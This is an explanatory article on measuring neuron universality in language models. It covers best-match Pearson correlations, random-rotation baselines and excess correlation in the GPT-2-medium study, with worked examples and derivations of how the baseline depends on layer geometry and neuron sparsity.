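# Random-rotation baselines and excess correlation in studies of universal neurons

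## Neurons, bases and the need for a chance level

Neuron universality is the degree to which separately trained neural networks contain the same individual neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, measure it by taking a neuron in one network and looking for a counterpart in another. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed universality as one of three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. If neurons recur, an explanation of a neuron in one network would carry over to others, which would save researchers who study single neurons from having to start again with each new model.

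A neuron's counterpart in a second network is usually scored by correlation, but a search through thousands of candidates can find a high correlation by chance, so the score needs a baseline. One solution is to rotate the second network's axes at random, repeat the search and subtract the resulting correlation from the original. The reason this comparison is sensible depends on what a neuron is and what a rotation does to it.

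### Activations and correlation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of learned weights, then applies a fixed function, the elementwise nonlinearity, to each resulting number separately. Each output of this function is one neuron's activation. The simplest common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

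Running the network over a long text and recording every activation gives a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to read such a table, by column for the whole layer's response to one input or by row for one neuron's activity across all inputs. Universality studies compare rows.

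They compare them with the Pearson correlation. For two neurons with activations x and y on the same tokens, means μ and standard deviations σ, it is

ρ = E[(x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ)] / (σₓσᵧ)

where E is the average over tokens. The value is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Because the formula removes the mean and divides by the spread, a neuron that fires ten times as strongly as its counterpart can still correlate with it perfectly. That was the reason for choosing it in one of the first studies of this kind, by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*. Pearson correlation misses relations that are not linear, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, a measure that catches any statistical dependence. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer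 stayed the same.

### Why counterparts need a search

The seed determines the random weights from which a network starts training. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture and training data. This is about the smallest difference two networks can have, so universality is most likely to be found between such networks.

Neuron 17 in network A has no particular connection with neuron 17 in network B. If two neurons in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, counted about 10^3498 possible reorderings for a small network with three layers of 512 units, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the random seed determines which of these equivalent orderings a training run reaches.

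The numbering therefore doesn't show which neurons correspond, so one has to search for matches. The best-match correlation of a neuron in A is its highest correlation with any candidate neuron in B. Several neurons in A can have the same best match in B. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter method that pairs every neuron with a unique partner, and found that the two methods mostly agreed where the correlations were high and disagreed where they were low.

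### A rotation of two neurons

In a layer with only two neurons, each token is a point in a plane, with the first neuron's activation along one axis and the second's along the other. A basis is a choice of axes for describing such points. In the native basis, each axis is an actual neuron.

Suppose the text has two independent features, f and g, with mean zero and equal variance. In network A, neuron 1 carries f and neuron 2 carries g. Network B has learned the same features in the other order. A search for the best match in B for each of A's neurons finds a correlation of 1.0 both times.

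Next, turn B's axes by 45 degrees. The points stay where they are relative to each other, but two new axes, the rotated units, now describe them:

- rotated unit 1 = (f + g)/√2
- rotated unit 2 = (f − g)/√2

Each is a mixture of both neurons. The correlation of f with the first mixture is 1/√2, or 0.71, because f supplies half of the mixture's variance and the correlation is the square root of that share. The correlations for the other combinations can be calculated in the same way.

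| | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 | B, rotated unit 1 | B, rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, neuron 1 (f) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A, neuron 2 (g) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Every best match has dropped from 1.0 to 0.71. Yet B has lost no information. Take a token on which f is 3 and g is 1. The rotated units read 2.83 and 1.41, and adding these two numbers and dividing by √2 gives back 3. The distance of the point from the origin is also unchanged, since 3² + 1² and 2.83² + 1.41² both come to 10. (If one ignores the sign of a correlation, 45 degrees is the worst angle for a match. At 90 degrees the new axes lie along the old ones again, with one of them flipped.)

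The same thing happens in real networks. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied a random rotation to the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Many of the layer's 64 filters detect edges at particular angles. After the rotation, hardly any edge detectors were visible, although the layer's geometry was unchanged.

### Privileged, convergent and crowded bases

Whether rotating a layer's output matters to the network depends on what comes after the layer. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, describe a case where it does not matter. A two-layer network with no nonlinearity computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and the Ws are weight matrices. If we rotate the first layer's output by a matrix O and fold the inverse rotation into the second layer, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which is the same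 function. A single neuron in such a network could therefore carry any mixture of the original neurons' outputs.

A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. If a two-neuron layer holds the values 3 and −1, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives 1 and 1 instead. A basis is called privileged when the network's operations treat its axes differently from other directions, as ReLU does here. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give transformer MLP layers as an example, and word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a network's input, as a counterexample. They also warn that a privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

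A convergent basis is one whose individual axes recur across independently trained networks. Networks A and B in the example have one, since each has a neuron for f and a neuron for g. Suppose a third network, C, has two neurons that carry (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2 and then pass through ReLU. Its basis is also privileged, because ReLU acts on its axes, but those axes differ from those of A and B. A basis can therefore be privileged in every network without being convergent across them. Khosla and Williams call the two possibilities the convergent basis hypothesis and the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Under the second, networks learn similar spaces but with arbitrarily rotated axes.

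The example gave each feature its own neuron, but real networks often represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Five directions cannot all lie along two axes, so some features must share units.

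A neuron in such a layer is likely to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, a polysemantic unit can still favour some of the things it responds to more than a random mixture of all units would, so its axis need not be arbitrary. The same combination of responses could also recur in another network. Best-match correlation bears only on whether a neuron has a counterpart, which is a separate question from whether its content makes sense to a human reader.

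### Rankings without a rotated comparison

Researchers used best-match correlations for years before anyone studying neurons in language models compared them with those from a rotated layer. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random initialization. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the most correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best-match correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The share of units with no match above 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

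The 92% figure may reflect a failure to converge, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what a layer of arbitrary axes would have scored. Li and colleagues came close to this issue when they asked whether poor matches arise because one network's space is a rotated version of the other's. They fitted sparse linear maps that predict a unit in one network from a few units in the other. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough for a good prediction. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but not the specific axes within them. However, these maps measure how well a chosen mixture of units can predict a unit, and they do not provide a chance level for the single best match.

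Two later studies used the correlation to rank neurons by importance. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) studied 18 models, most of which translated from English into one of five languages. Its MaxCorr score is a neuron's highest absolute correlation with any neuron in any other model. MinCorr takes the neuron's best match in each of the other models and keeps the lowest of these correlations, which favours neurons with counterparts in every model. The researchers tested the rankings by setting neurons to zero and measuring translation quality in BLEU, a score of overlap with human translations. Erasing the top 10%, or 50 neurons, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 10%.

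In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) scored neurons by their best correlation with any neuron of another model trained for the same task. Their results for translation were similar, with a loss of 15 to 20 points for the top 50 neurons and half a point for the bottom 50. They also checked whether the score merely picks out neurons whose activations vary a lot. Rankings by variance or by distance from the mean shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking.

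This is good evidence that highly ranked neurons matter to the network, but much weaker evidence that the neurons are special as axes. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions that mix many neurons, using a method called SVCCA, which finds the combinations of units that two networks share most closely. Erasing five of those directions lowered performance by 15 points, roughly as much as erasing 50 neurons, so important shared information does not have to sit on single neurons. Many of their top neurons also tracked a word's position in the sentence, a strong and simple signal that many different axes of a layer might pick up. A high score for a position neuron could therefore mean that both networks have a neuron dedicated to position, or that position is so prominent in both that almost any axis would correlate with it.

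The two-neuron example has the same problem. After the rotation, B's axes are arbitrary mixtures, but every neuron in A still has a match of 0.71, so all of them would pass a cut-off of 0.5. Any best match is partly due to taking the maximum over many candidates and partly due to the geometry that the two layers share. Both effects can occur even if the networks have no neurons in common.

A rotated baseline measures the score obtained when the other network's neurons are replaced by arbitrary axes of the same space. The excess correlation is how much higher the actual neurons score, which in the example is 1.0 − 0.71 = 0.29. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) applied this comparison to language models trained from five seeds, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used it to study how universal neurons emerge during training.

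Whether two networks are related at all is a different question, which researchers can answer with measures that ignore rotation, such as centered kernel alignment. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used this measure to find consistent relationships between the layers of networks trained from different initializations. In the two-neuron example, centered kernel alignment gives A and B a perfect score both before and after the rotation, while the best-match correlation falls from 1.0 to 0.71.

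## How the GPT-2 study measured best matches and subtracted a rotated baseline

Gurnee and colleagues defined excess correlation to count the neurons that recur in language models that differ only in random seed. They distinguished four kinds of universality. Networks may give the same outputs for the same inputs (functional), compute them through the same steps (algorithmic), hold the same information in their layers (representational), or have individual components that do the same specialized job (implementation). Counting recurring neurons measures implementation universality. They intended their count as a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur in models that also differ in size or training data.

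### Five models and 100 million tokens

The main experiment used five versions of GPT-2-medium, labelled a to e, from a Stanford replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 series. Each has 24 layers of 4,096 MLP neurons, or 98,304 in total. Their nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, while large negative inputs come out close to zero, and the output never falls below about −0.17.

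All five models tokenize text the same way, so every activation in one model corresponds to an activation in each of the others at the same token. The method requires this in practice, and Gurnee and colleagues name differences in tokenization as an obstacle to comparing models from different families.

The study compared neurons on text from the test set of the Pile, a large mixed collection that includes medical abstracts and some text in other languages. This text was more varied than the models' training data, OpenWebText, which is a collection of web pages. The sample was 100 million tokens, in passages of 512 tokens, half the maximum length the models can handle. A sample this large helps with neurons that rarely fire, because a neuron that responds to one token in a million still fires about 100 times.

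The researchers excluded padding (which fills up short passages), newlines, and the marker that opens each passage when they computed correlations. They do not give a reason, but a likely one for excluding the marker is that language models often have neurons that respond very strongly to it. Suppose two neurons are unrelated on ordinary text, where each has a standard deviation of 1, but both jump by 50 on the marker. The marker is one token in 512, so the jumps add 50² × (1/512) × (511/512), or about 4.9, to each neuron's variance and to their covariance. The correlation between them is then about 4.9 / (1 + 4.9) = 0.83, entirely because of one token per passage. Rotated units would also jump on the marker, so subtracting a baseline would remove part of the inflation, but a real counterpart would have less room to exceed the baseline.

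### Correlations from running sums

A direct way to compute the correlations would be to record every activation in two models and then compare the rows. Gurnee and colleagues rule this out because the recordings would take up "36 petabytes". That figure is about a thousand times too high:

- 98,304 neurons × 2 models = 196,608 activations per token
- 196,608 × 100 million tokens = 19.7 trillion activations
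- 19.7 trillion × 2 bytes = 39.3 trillion bytes

This is 39.3 terabytes, or 35.8 tebibytes (a tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 1.1 terabytes), so the 36 is right if the unit is tebibytes and each activation takes two bytes. At four bytes per activation, it would be 72 tebibytes. The journal version of June 2024 also has the slip, but it doesn't affect the results, and 39 terabytes is still awkward to store and reread.

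The solution is to process the text in a stream and throw the activations away after use. For two neurons with activations x and y on n tokens, the Pearson correlation can take this form:

ρ = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) / ( √(Σx² − n·x̄²) · √(Σy² − n·ȳ²) )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means. Everything on the right-hand side comes from five sums and the number of tokens, and one can update a sum without remembering what went into it. With four tokens, for example, the sums might look like this:

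| Token | x | y | xy | x² | y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 9 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 30 |

The means are 1 and 2, so the numerator is 17 − 4 × 1 × 2 = 9 and the denominator is √6 × √14 = 9.17. The correlation is 0.98. On a fifth token, x is 4 and y is 2. The sums can be updated without going back to the first four tokens. They become 8, 10, 25, 26 and 34, and the correlation falls to 0.66.

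For whole models, the running totals are four vectors and one matrix. Two vectors hold the mean and the sum of squares for each neuron in model a, and the other two hold the same for the comparison model. The matrix holds the sum of products xy for every pair of neurons, one from each model. It has 98,304 × 98,304 entries, or about 9.7 billion, which fill 39 gigabytes at four bytes each. That is a thousandth of the space for the raw activations, and the matrix stays the same size however long the text is.

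The remaining difficulty is computing time. Every token adds a product to each of the 9.7 billion entries, for a total of almost 10¹⁸ multiplications per comparison model. Gurnee and colleagues cite the amount of computation these pairwise correlations require as one reason it is difficult to extend the work across model sizes. The same scheme works for the baseline if the comparison model's activations are multiplied by the random matrix before they are added to the sums.

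### The excess formula, term by term

The excess correlation of neuron i in model a is

ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) · Σₘ ( maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ − maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ )

where the sum runs over the comparison models m.

| Term | Meaning | In the GPT-2-medium experiment |
|---|---|---|
| i | the neuron that receives the score | any of the 98,304 neurons in model a |
| M | the set of comparison models | b, c, d and e, so the sum is divided by 4 |
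| ρᵢⱼ | correlation of neuron i with neuron j of model m | 9.7 billion values per comparison model |
| maxⱼ ρᵢⱼ | best-match correlation | the highest of 98,304 values |
| ρ̄ᵢⱼ | correlation of neuron i with rotated unit j of model m | the same calculation after a random mixing of each layer |
| maxⱼ ρ̄ᵢⱼ | rotated baseline | the highest of the values for rotated units |

To get the rotated units of a layer, Gurnee and colleagues multiply its activations by a random matrix R with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, whose entries come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If vₖ is the activation of the layer's neuron k, rotated unit j has the activation

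(RV)ⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼₖ·vₖ

which is a random weighted sum of all 4,096 neurons in the layer. They call this an approximate rotation, since a Gaussian matrix does not preserve distances exactly. The mixing stays within a layer, so a rotated unit from layer 5 contains nothing from layer 6. Neuron i itself stays as it is. Only the comparison model loses its native basis.

The search for the best match covers the whole comparison model, so a neuron in layer 3 of model a can have its best match in layer 3 or layer 20 of model b. It is less clear whether the rotated search is equally wide. The notation suggests that it is, because the researchers write the set of rotated units as the counterpart of the full set of neurons, but they define the mixing for "a particular layer" and do not state which layers the rotated maximum covers. They also do not state how many matrices they drew. They could have drawn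 a new one for each of the 24 layers in each of the four comparison models, 96 in all, or reused a single matrix throughout. Anyone who repeats the study should check both points in the public code, in the repository universal-neurons (by wesg52).

The highest correlation in one layer can never exceed the highest across all 24, so searching fewer layers for the rotated baseline could only lower the baseline and raise the excess. For a fair comparison, both searches need the same number of candidates.

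The maximum is taken over signed correlations, unlike in the scores of Bau and colleagues, so a correlation of 0.1 counts as a better match than one of −0.9. This suits GELU neurons, many of which are near zero most of the time and occasionally jump to a high value. A mirror image of such a neuron would occasionally have to drop to a large negative value, which GELU cannot produce. The sign makes less difference to the baseline, because a random mixture of neurons is as likely to occur as its negative.

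The formula takes the maximum correlation in each comparison model separately and then averages the results, so it does not measure whether the four best matches resemble each other. If neuron i has correlation r with its matches in models b and c, the correlation between those two matches could be as low as 2r² − 1. When r is 0.9, this lower limit is 0.62, so all three neurons must be correlated with one another. When r is 0.7, the limit is −0.02, so the two matches could be uncorrelated, each responding to a different part of what neuron i responds to. A high excess is therefore good evidence that a neuron recurs across all five models only if the underlying correlations are also high.

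### One neuron, four comparison models

Take an invented neuron in model a that fires on the names of months. Suppose the two searches give these results:

| Comparison model | Best-match correlation | Rotated baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| d | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| e | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The neuron's excess correlation is 0.52, whether one averages the four differences or subtracts the mean baseline from the mean best match. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so the neuron counts as universal.

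The months neuron passes even though model e has no very good counterpart for it. The difference in e is only 0.35, but the larger differences in the other three models raise the average enough. If the best match in e were 0.50 instead of 0.61, the excess would be 0.49 and the neuron would not count, even with the same matches in b, c and d. An advantage of averaging is that one odd training run does not automatically disqualify a neuron. The months neuron would fail a stricter rule that required a difference above 0.5 in every comparison model.

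A second invented neuron has the same best matches but a mean baseline of 0.45, so its excess is 0.33. The two neurons are equally universal by raw correlation, but arbitrary axes already account for more than half of the second one's score. The subtraction also limits how large the excess can be. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a neuron with a baseline of 0.55 has an excess of at most 0.45 and could not pass the threshold even if each of the other models contained a perfect copy of it.

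### What the study found in GPT-2-medium

For every neuron in model a, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the mean best-match correlation over models b to e, the mean rotated baseline and the excess. Their main figure shows the distribution of each quantity over the 98,304 neurons.

The average excess is the average best match minus the average baseline, but the rest of the excess distribution can't be worked out from the distributions of best matches and baselines, because each neuron's baseline is subtracted from its own best match. Suppose two neurons have best matches of 0.9 and 0.6, and their baselines are 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. If the neuron with the better match has the higher baseline, both have an excess of 0.4. If it has the lower baseline, the excesses are 0.7 and 0.1, and one neuron passes the threshold. The figure's curves for best matches and baselines would be identical in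 both cases, so only the excess curve shows how many neurons stand out from their own baseline.

In GPT-2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons have an excess above 0.5, which works out to 1.27%. Elsewhere the text gives 1.23%, or about 1,209 neurons. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to affect any conclusion. The study's abstract gives a wider range of 1 to 5% because it includes similar experiments on GPT-2-small and a Pythia model.

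The 1,253 universal neurons are all in model a. Several of them can have the same best match in another model, so they may correspond to fewer than 1,253 different neurons in model b. Counting the universal neurons in model b would require a search in the other direction.

#### Agreement between the comparison models

Because an average over the four comparison models could hide large differences between them, Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron's highest and lowest best-match correlations across those models. Apart from the sign, these are the MaxCorr and MinCorr scores of Bau and colleagues. The gap averages 0.049 for all neurons and 0.105 for universal neurons. The months neuron, with a gap of 0.27, would be unusual by this standard.

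The choice of comparison model makes little difference for a typical neuron, and a study with one comparison model instead of four would probably have found similar overall results. The choice could still matter for neurons near the threshold, since a shift of 0.1 is enough to move many of them across it.

But the small gap is not evidence that the neurons themselves recur. Almost 99% of the neurons behind the 0.049 figure are not universal, and their best matches are about equally mediocre in all four models. We would expect this if their scores came mainly from geometry that all the models share, because arbitrary axes in b, c, d and e would then give similar scores too. The larger gap among universal neurons also makes sense, because a neuron with a close counterpart in three models will score much lower in the fourth if that model lacks one. Comparing gaps in the excess correlation, computed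 model by model, would test consistency more directly than comparing gaps in the raw correlation.

#### Matches at similar depth

Because the search covered all layers, the researchers could also calculate, for each layer of model a, the share of neurons whose best match was in each layer of another model. They averaged these shares over the four comparison models. The best matches were concentrated at similar depths, whereas each of the 24 layers would have received about 4% of them if depth were irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as evidence that neurons perform computations specific to their depth.

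This result again uses best matches for all neurons without subtracting a baseline. Layers at the same depth in two models probably have more similar geometry than layers far apart, so rotated units would probably also tend to match at similar depths. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about layers than about single neurons. Restricting the analysis to the 1,253 universal neurons, or adding a rotated comparison, would help separate similarity between layers from similarity between single neurons.

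If good matches are nearly always close in depth, searching the whole model adds little, and the researchers suggest that studies of larger models could compare only adjacent layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs of layers between them. Keeping only pairs at the same depth or one layer apart would leave 70 and cut the computation by about 88%. The rotated search would have to be limited to the same pairs, because a larger pool of candidates would raise the baseline.

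#### The threshold of 0.5

The count of 1,253 universal neurons depends on the researchers' choice of 0.5 as the cut-off for excess correlation. They write that there is "no principled threshold" at which a neuron should count as universal, and a neuron with an excess of 0.49 is hardly different from one at 0.51.

The journal version adds a graph showing, for each model family, what fraction of neurons would pass at any threshold, so readers who think 0.5 is too strict or too lenient can see the effect of changing it. The conclusion also changed. In January 2024, Gurnee and colleagues wrote that only about 1 to 5% of neurons "are universal across models" and took this as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. In June, they wrote instead that 1 to 5% of neurons pass "a certain threshold of universality", and they dropped the remark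 about the unit of analysis.

The later wording fits the method better. An excess of 0.3 averaged over four models may still be a real difference between neurons and arbitrary axes, and a "non-universal" neuron with that score still has a partial counterpart.

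## Building the rotated baseline and working out its size

Gurnee and colleagues plot the baselines for GPT-2-medium but do not explain why some neurons have higher baselines than others. A few lines of algebra give a rough explanation, because the correlation between a neuron and a random mixture depends only on variances and covariances.

### What a rotation keeps and what it changes

Let the vector v hold the activations of a layer's neurons on one token, with each neuron's mean subtracted. An exact rotation multiplies v by an orthogonal matrix Q, one for which QᵀQ is the identity. The squared length of Qv is vᵀQᵀQv = vᵀv, so the rotation preserves the length of v. By the same argument, it preserves the distance between the activation vectors of any two tokens.

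The layer's total variance is the average squared length of v, so it also stays the same, but the rotation redistributes it among the units. If one neuron has a variance of 100 and 99 others each have a variance of 1, the total is 199 before and after. After the rotation, each of the 100 units has a variance of about 2 on average.

A linear readout is a weighted sum of activations, w·v, such as a simple classifier trained on the layer. Applying the weights Qw to the rotated activations gives the same output, so a linear readout can recover the same information from the rotated units as from the neurons. Several similarity measures besides centered kernel alignment are unchanged by rotations for this reason. Khosla and Williams list canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance, and *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) adds the principal angles between subspaces.

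Rotation makes each unit a mixture of the original neurons, which changes the shape of its activation distribution. Many GELU neurons have sparse, skewed activations, with rare jumps to high values. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardized variable, measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 98 for an on/off neuron that is active on 1% of tokens. If 100 independent neurons like this are mixed with random weights, a typical mixture has a kurtosis of about 5.8. With 4,096 neurons, the kurtosis is 3.07, and the mixture is hard to distinguish from a normal distribution.

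### The correlation of one rotated unit

Let z be a neuron in network A, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. The layer in network B has a covariance matrix S, with the neurons' variances on its diagonal, and the vector c holds the covariance of z with each of B's neurons. A rotated unit with weights r has the activation r·v. Its covariance with z is r·c and its variance is rᵀSr, so the correlation is

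ρ = r·c / √(rᵀSr)

If the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the numerator is a sum of normal variables, with mean 0 and variance |c|², the sum of the squared entries of c.

Under the square root is the sum of rₖrₗSₖₗ over all pairs of neurons k and l. The terms for two different neurons average to zero, and rₖ² averages 1, so the expected value is the sum of the neurons' variances, called the trace of S. If many directions contribute to the variance, the random fluctuations largely cancel and rᵀSr is close to the trace on almost every draw. The correlation is then approximately normal, with mean 0 and

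standard deviation = |c| / √(trace of S)

In the earlier two-neuron example, the neuron for f has a covariance of 1 with one of B's neurons and 0 with the other, and the trace is 2, so the formula gives 1/√2 = 0.71. This matches the root mean square correlation over all possible angles, which is also the correlation after a 45-degree turn.

Principal components make the formula easier to interpret. These are the uncorrelated directions of a layer in order of variance. If component k carries a share sₖ of the layer's variance and has correlation aₖ with the neuron, then

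(standard deviation)² = Σₖ sₖ·aₖ²

A neuron therefore gets a high baseline if it correlates with components that carry a lot of the variance in B's layer. The sum of the aₖ² is the share of the neuron's variance that a linear readout of B's layer could predict. The baseline is low if B's layer represents the neuron poorly, or represents it well but in directions with little variance.

Sampling error, which the above leaves out, can also make unrelated neurons correlate. With n independent tokens, the correlation between two unrelated neurons has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest correlation among 98,304 unrelated candidates would be about 0.14 with 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.0004 with 100 million. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real figure is somewhat higher but still negligible. The baseline in a study of this size therefore comes almost entirely from shared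 geometry.

### The best of 98,304 rotated units

The baseline is the highest of many such correlations. Among 98,304 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is on average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. This maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. Among 4,096 draws, the number of neurons in one GPT-2-medium layer, it averages about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

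Suppose a neuron lies wholly in the other layer's space, so that a linear readout could predict it perfectly, and the layer's variance is spread evenly over d directions. Then every share sₖ is 1/d, the aₖ² add up to 1, and the standard deviation is 1/√d. The exact distribution is also known in this case, because the correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between a fixed direction and a random one in d dimensions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the density of θ as proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). The exact columns below follow from this density.

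| Directions d | Standard deviation | 4.4 standard deviations | Exact mean, best of 98,304 | Exact mean, best of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

These figures were not measured on any model. Those for 98,304 draws are also based on the assumption that the neuron fits equally well into all 24 layers, which is unlikely.

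The normal approximation works well down to about 100 directions but breaks down below that. At d = 10, it gives an impossible correlation of 1.39 because it treats the denominator as fixed. With 20 directions of equal variance, a unit that gives the neuron's direction a weight of 4.4 has a variance of about 4.4² + 19 = 38 rather than the assumed 20, so its correlation is 0.71 instead of 0.98. The exact figure of 0.80 is slightly higher because the best match can also be a unit with a smaller weight on the neuron's direction and unusually small weights on everything else.

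Cai and colleagues note that the distribution of angles is already very close to normal in five dimensions. This is true of its centre, but a maximum over many draws depends on the far tail. The accuracy of the normal approximation there depends on how the logarithm of the number of draws compares with the number of dimensions. The natural logarithm of 98,304 is 11.5, which is small compared with 4,096 but not with 20.

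#### Uneven variance

Variance is spread unevenly across the components of real layers. Suppose one component carries 10% of a layer's variance and 4,095 others share the remaining 90% equally. The best of 98,304 rotated units then has a correlation of about 0.83 with a neuron that matches the large component, but only about 0.07 with a neuron that matches one of the small components, even though both neurons have a perfect linear match in the layer.

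This makes it risky to describe a layer's baseline by its effective dimension alone. A common definition of effective dimension is the squared sum of the component variances divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 98 for this layer. Neither neuron's baseline is near the value of about 0.42 that one might then expect from the table. The position neurons in Bau and colleagues' translation models could be practical examples of neurons that match a large component.

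### Why sparse neurons get low baselines

A neuron that is active on few tokens cannot correlate strongly with a unit whose activations are normally distributed. We can see why by comparing an on/off neuron b, which equals 1 on a share p of tokens and 0 on the rest, with a normally distributed rotated unit u that has mean 0 and variance 1.

1. The standard deviation of b is √(p(1 − p)).
2. The covariance of b and u is the average of u·b over all tokens. Only the tokens on which b is active contribute to it.
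3. For a given p, this average is highest if b is active exactly where u is highest, that is, where u exceeds the cut-off t that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p.
4. In that case, the average is the integral of u·φ(u) from t to infinity, where φ is the standard normal density. Since the derivative of −φ(u) is u·φ(u), the integral equals φ(t).

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives the limit:

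ρ ≤ φ(t) / √(p(1 − p))

For p = 1%, the cut-off is 2.33, φ(t) is 0.0267 and the denominator is 0.0995, so the limit is 0.27.

| Share of tokens on which the neuron is active | Cut-off t | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.04 |

Gradstein (1986), in *Maximal Correlation Between Normal and Dichotomous Variables*, recommended judging an observed correlation of this type against this limit instead of against 1. *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions* contains the same expression, which peaks at 0.7979 when the split between on and off is even.

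Unlike a simple switch, a GELU neuron varies in activation while it is on. This variation usually doesn't raise the limit much and can lower it. For example, if a neuron is zero up to the 1% cut-off and then rises linearly with u from zero, its correlation with u is only 0.22.

#### How the limit fits with the geometry

The two calculations seem to conflict. The correlation formula uses only c and S, so it does not depend on a neuron's sparsity. For a neuron that lies wholly in a layer with 100 equal directions, the table gives a baseline of 0.42. But if that neuron is active on only 1% of tokens, its limit should be 0.27.

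This is because rotated units in such a layer need not be normal. If the 100 directions are independent 1% neurons, a typical rotated unit has a kurtosis of 5.8, as calculated above. The best match will be further from normal than most because it gives unusually large weight to one sparse neuron. With 4,096 directions, the rotated units are almost exactly normal, but the geometry limits the baseline to 0.07 anyway.

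The limit is therefore an upper bound on the baseline, and the covariances determine how far below it the baseline lies. The bound is useful because applying it doesn't require knowing the covariances. If the rotated units are close to normal, including the ones the search selects, a sparse neuron must have a low baseline.

Under these conditions, a neuron that is active on 1% of tokens and has a perfect copy in the other network has an excess of at least 0.73. For a perfectly copied neuron that is active half the time, the excess could be as low as 0.20. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to be active less often than other neurons in their layer, with inputs to the nonlinearity that are usually negative and occasionally very positive. Sparse neurons may really recur more often, but subtracting the baseline also makes it easier for them to pass a fixed threshold.

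### When rotated units are not normal

*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) summarizes a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman on when random mixtures look normal, and derives error bounds for finite data. By this theorem, most random mixtures of a layer's neurons are close to normal if the activation vectors of different tokens have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular. The individual neurons can have any distribution.

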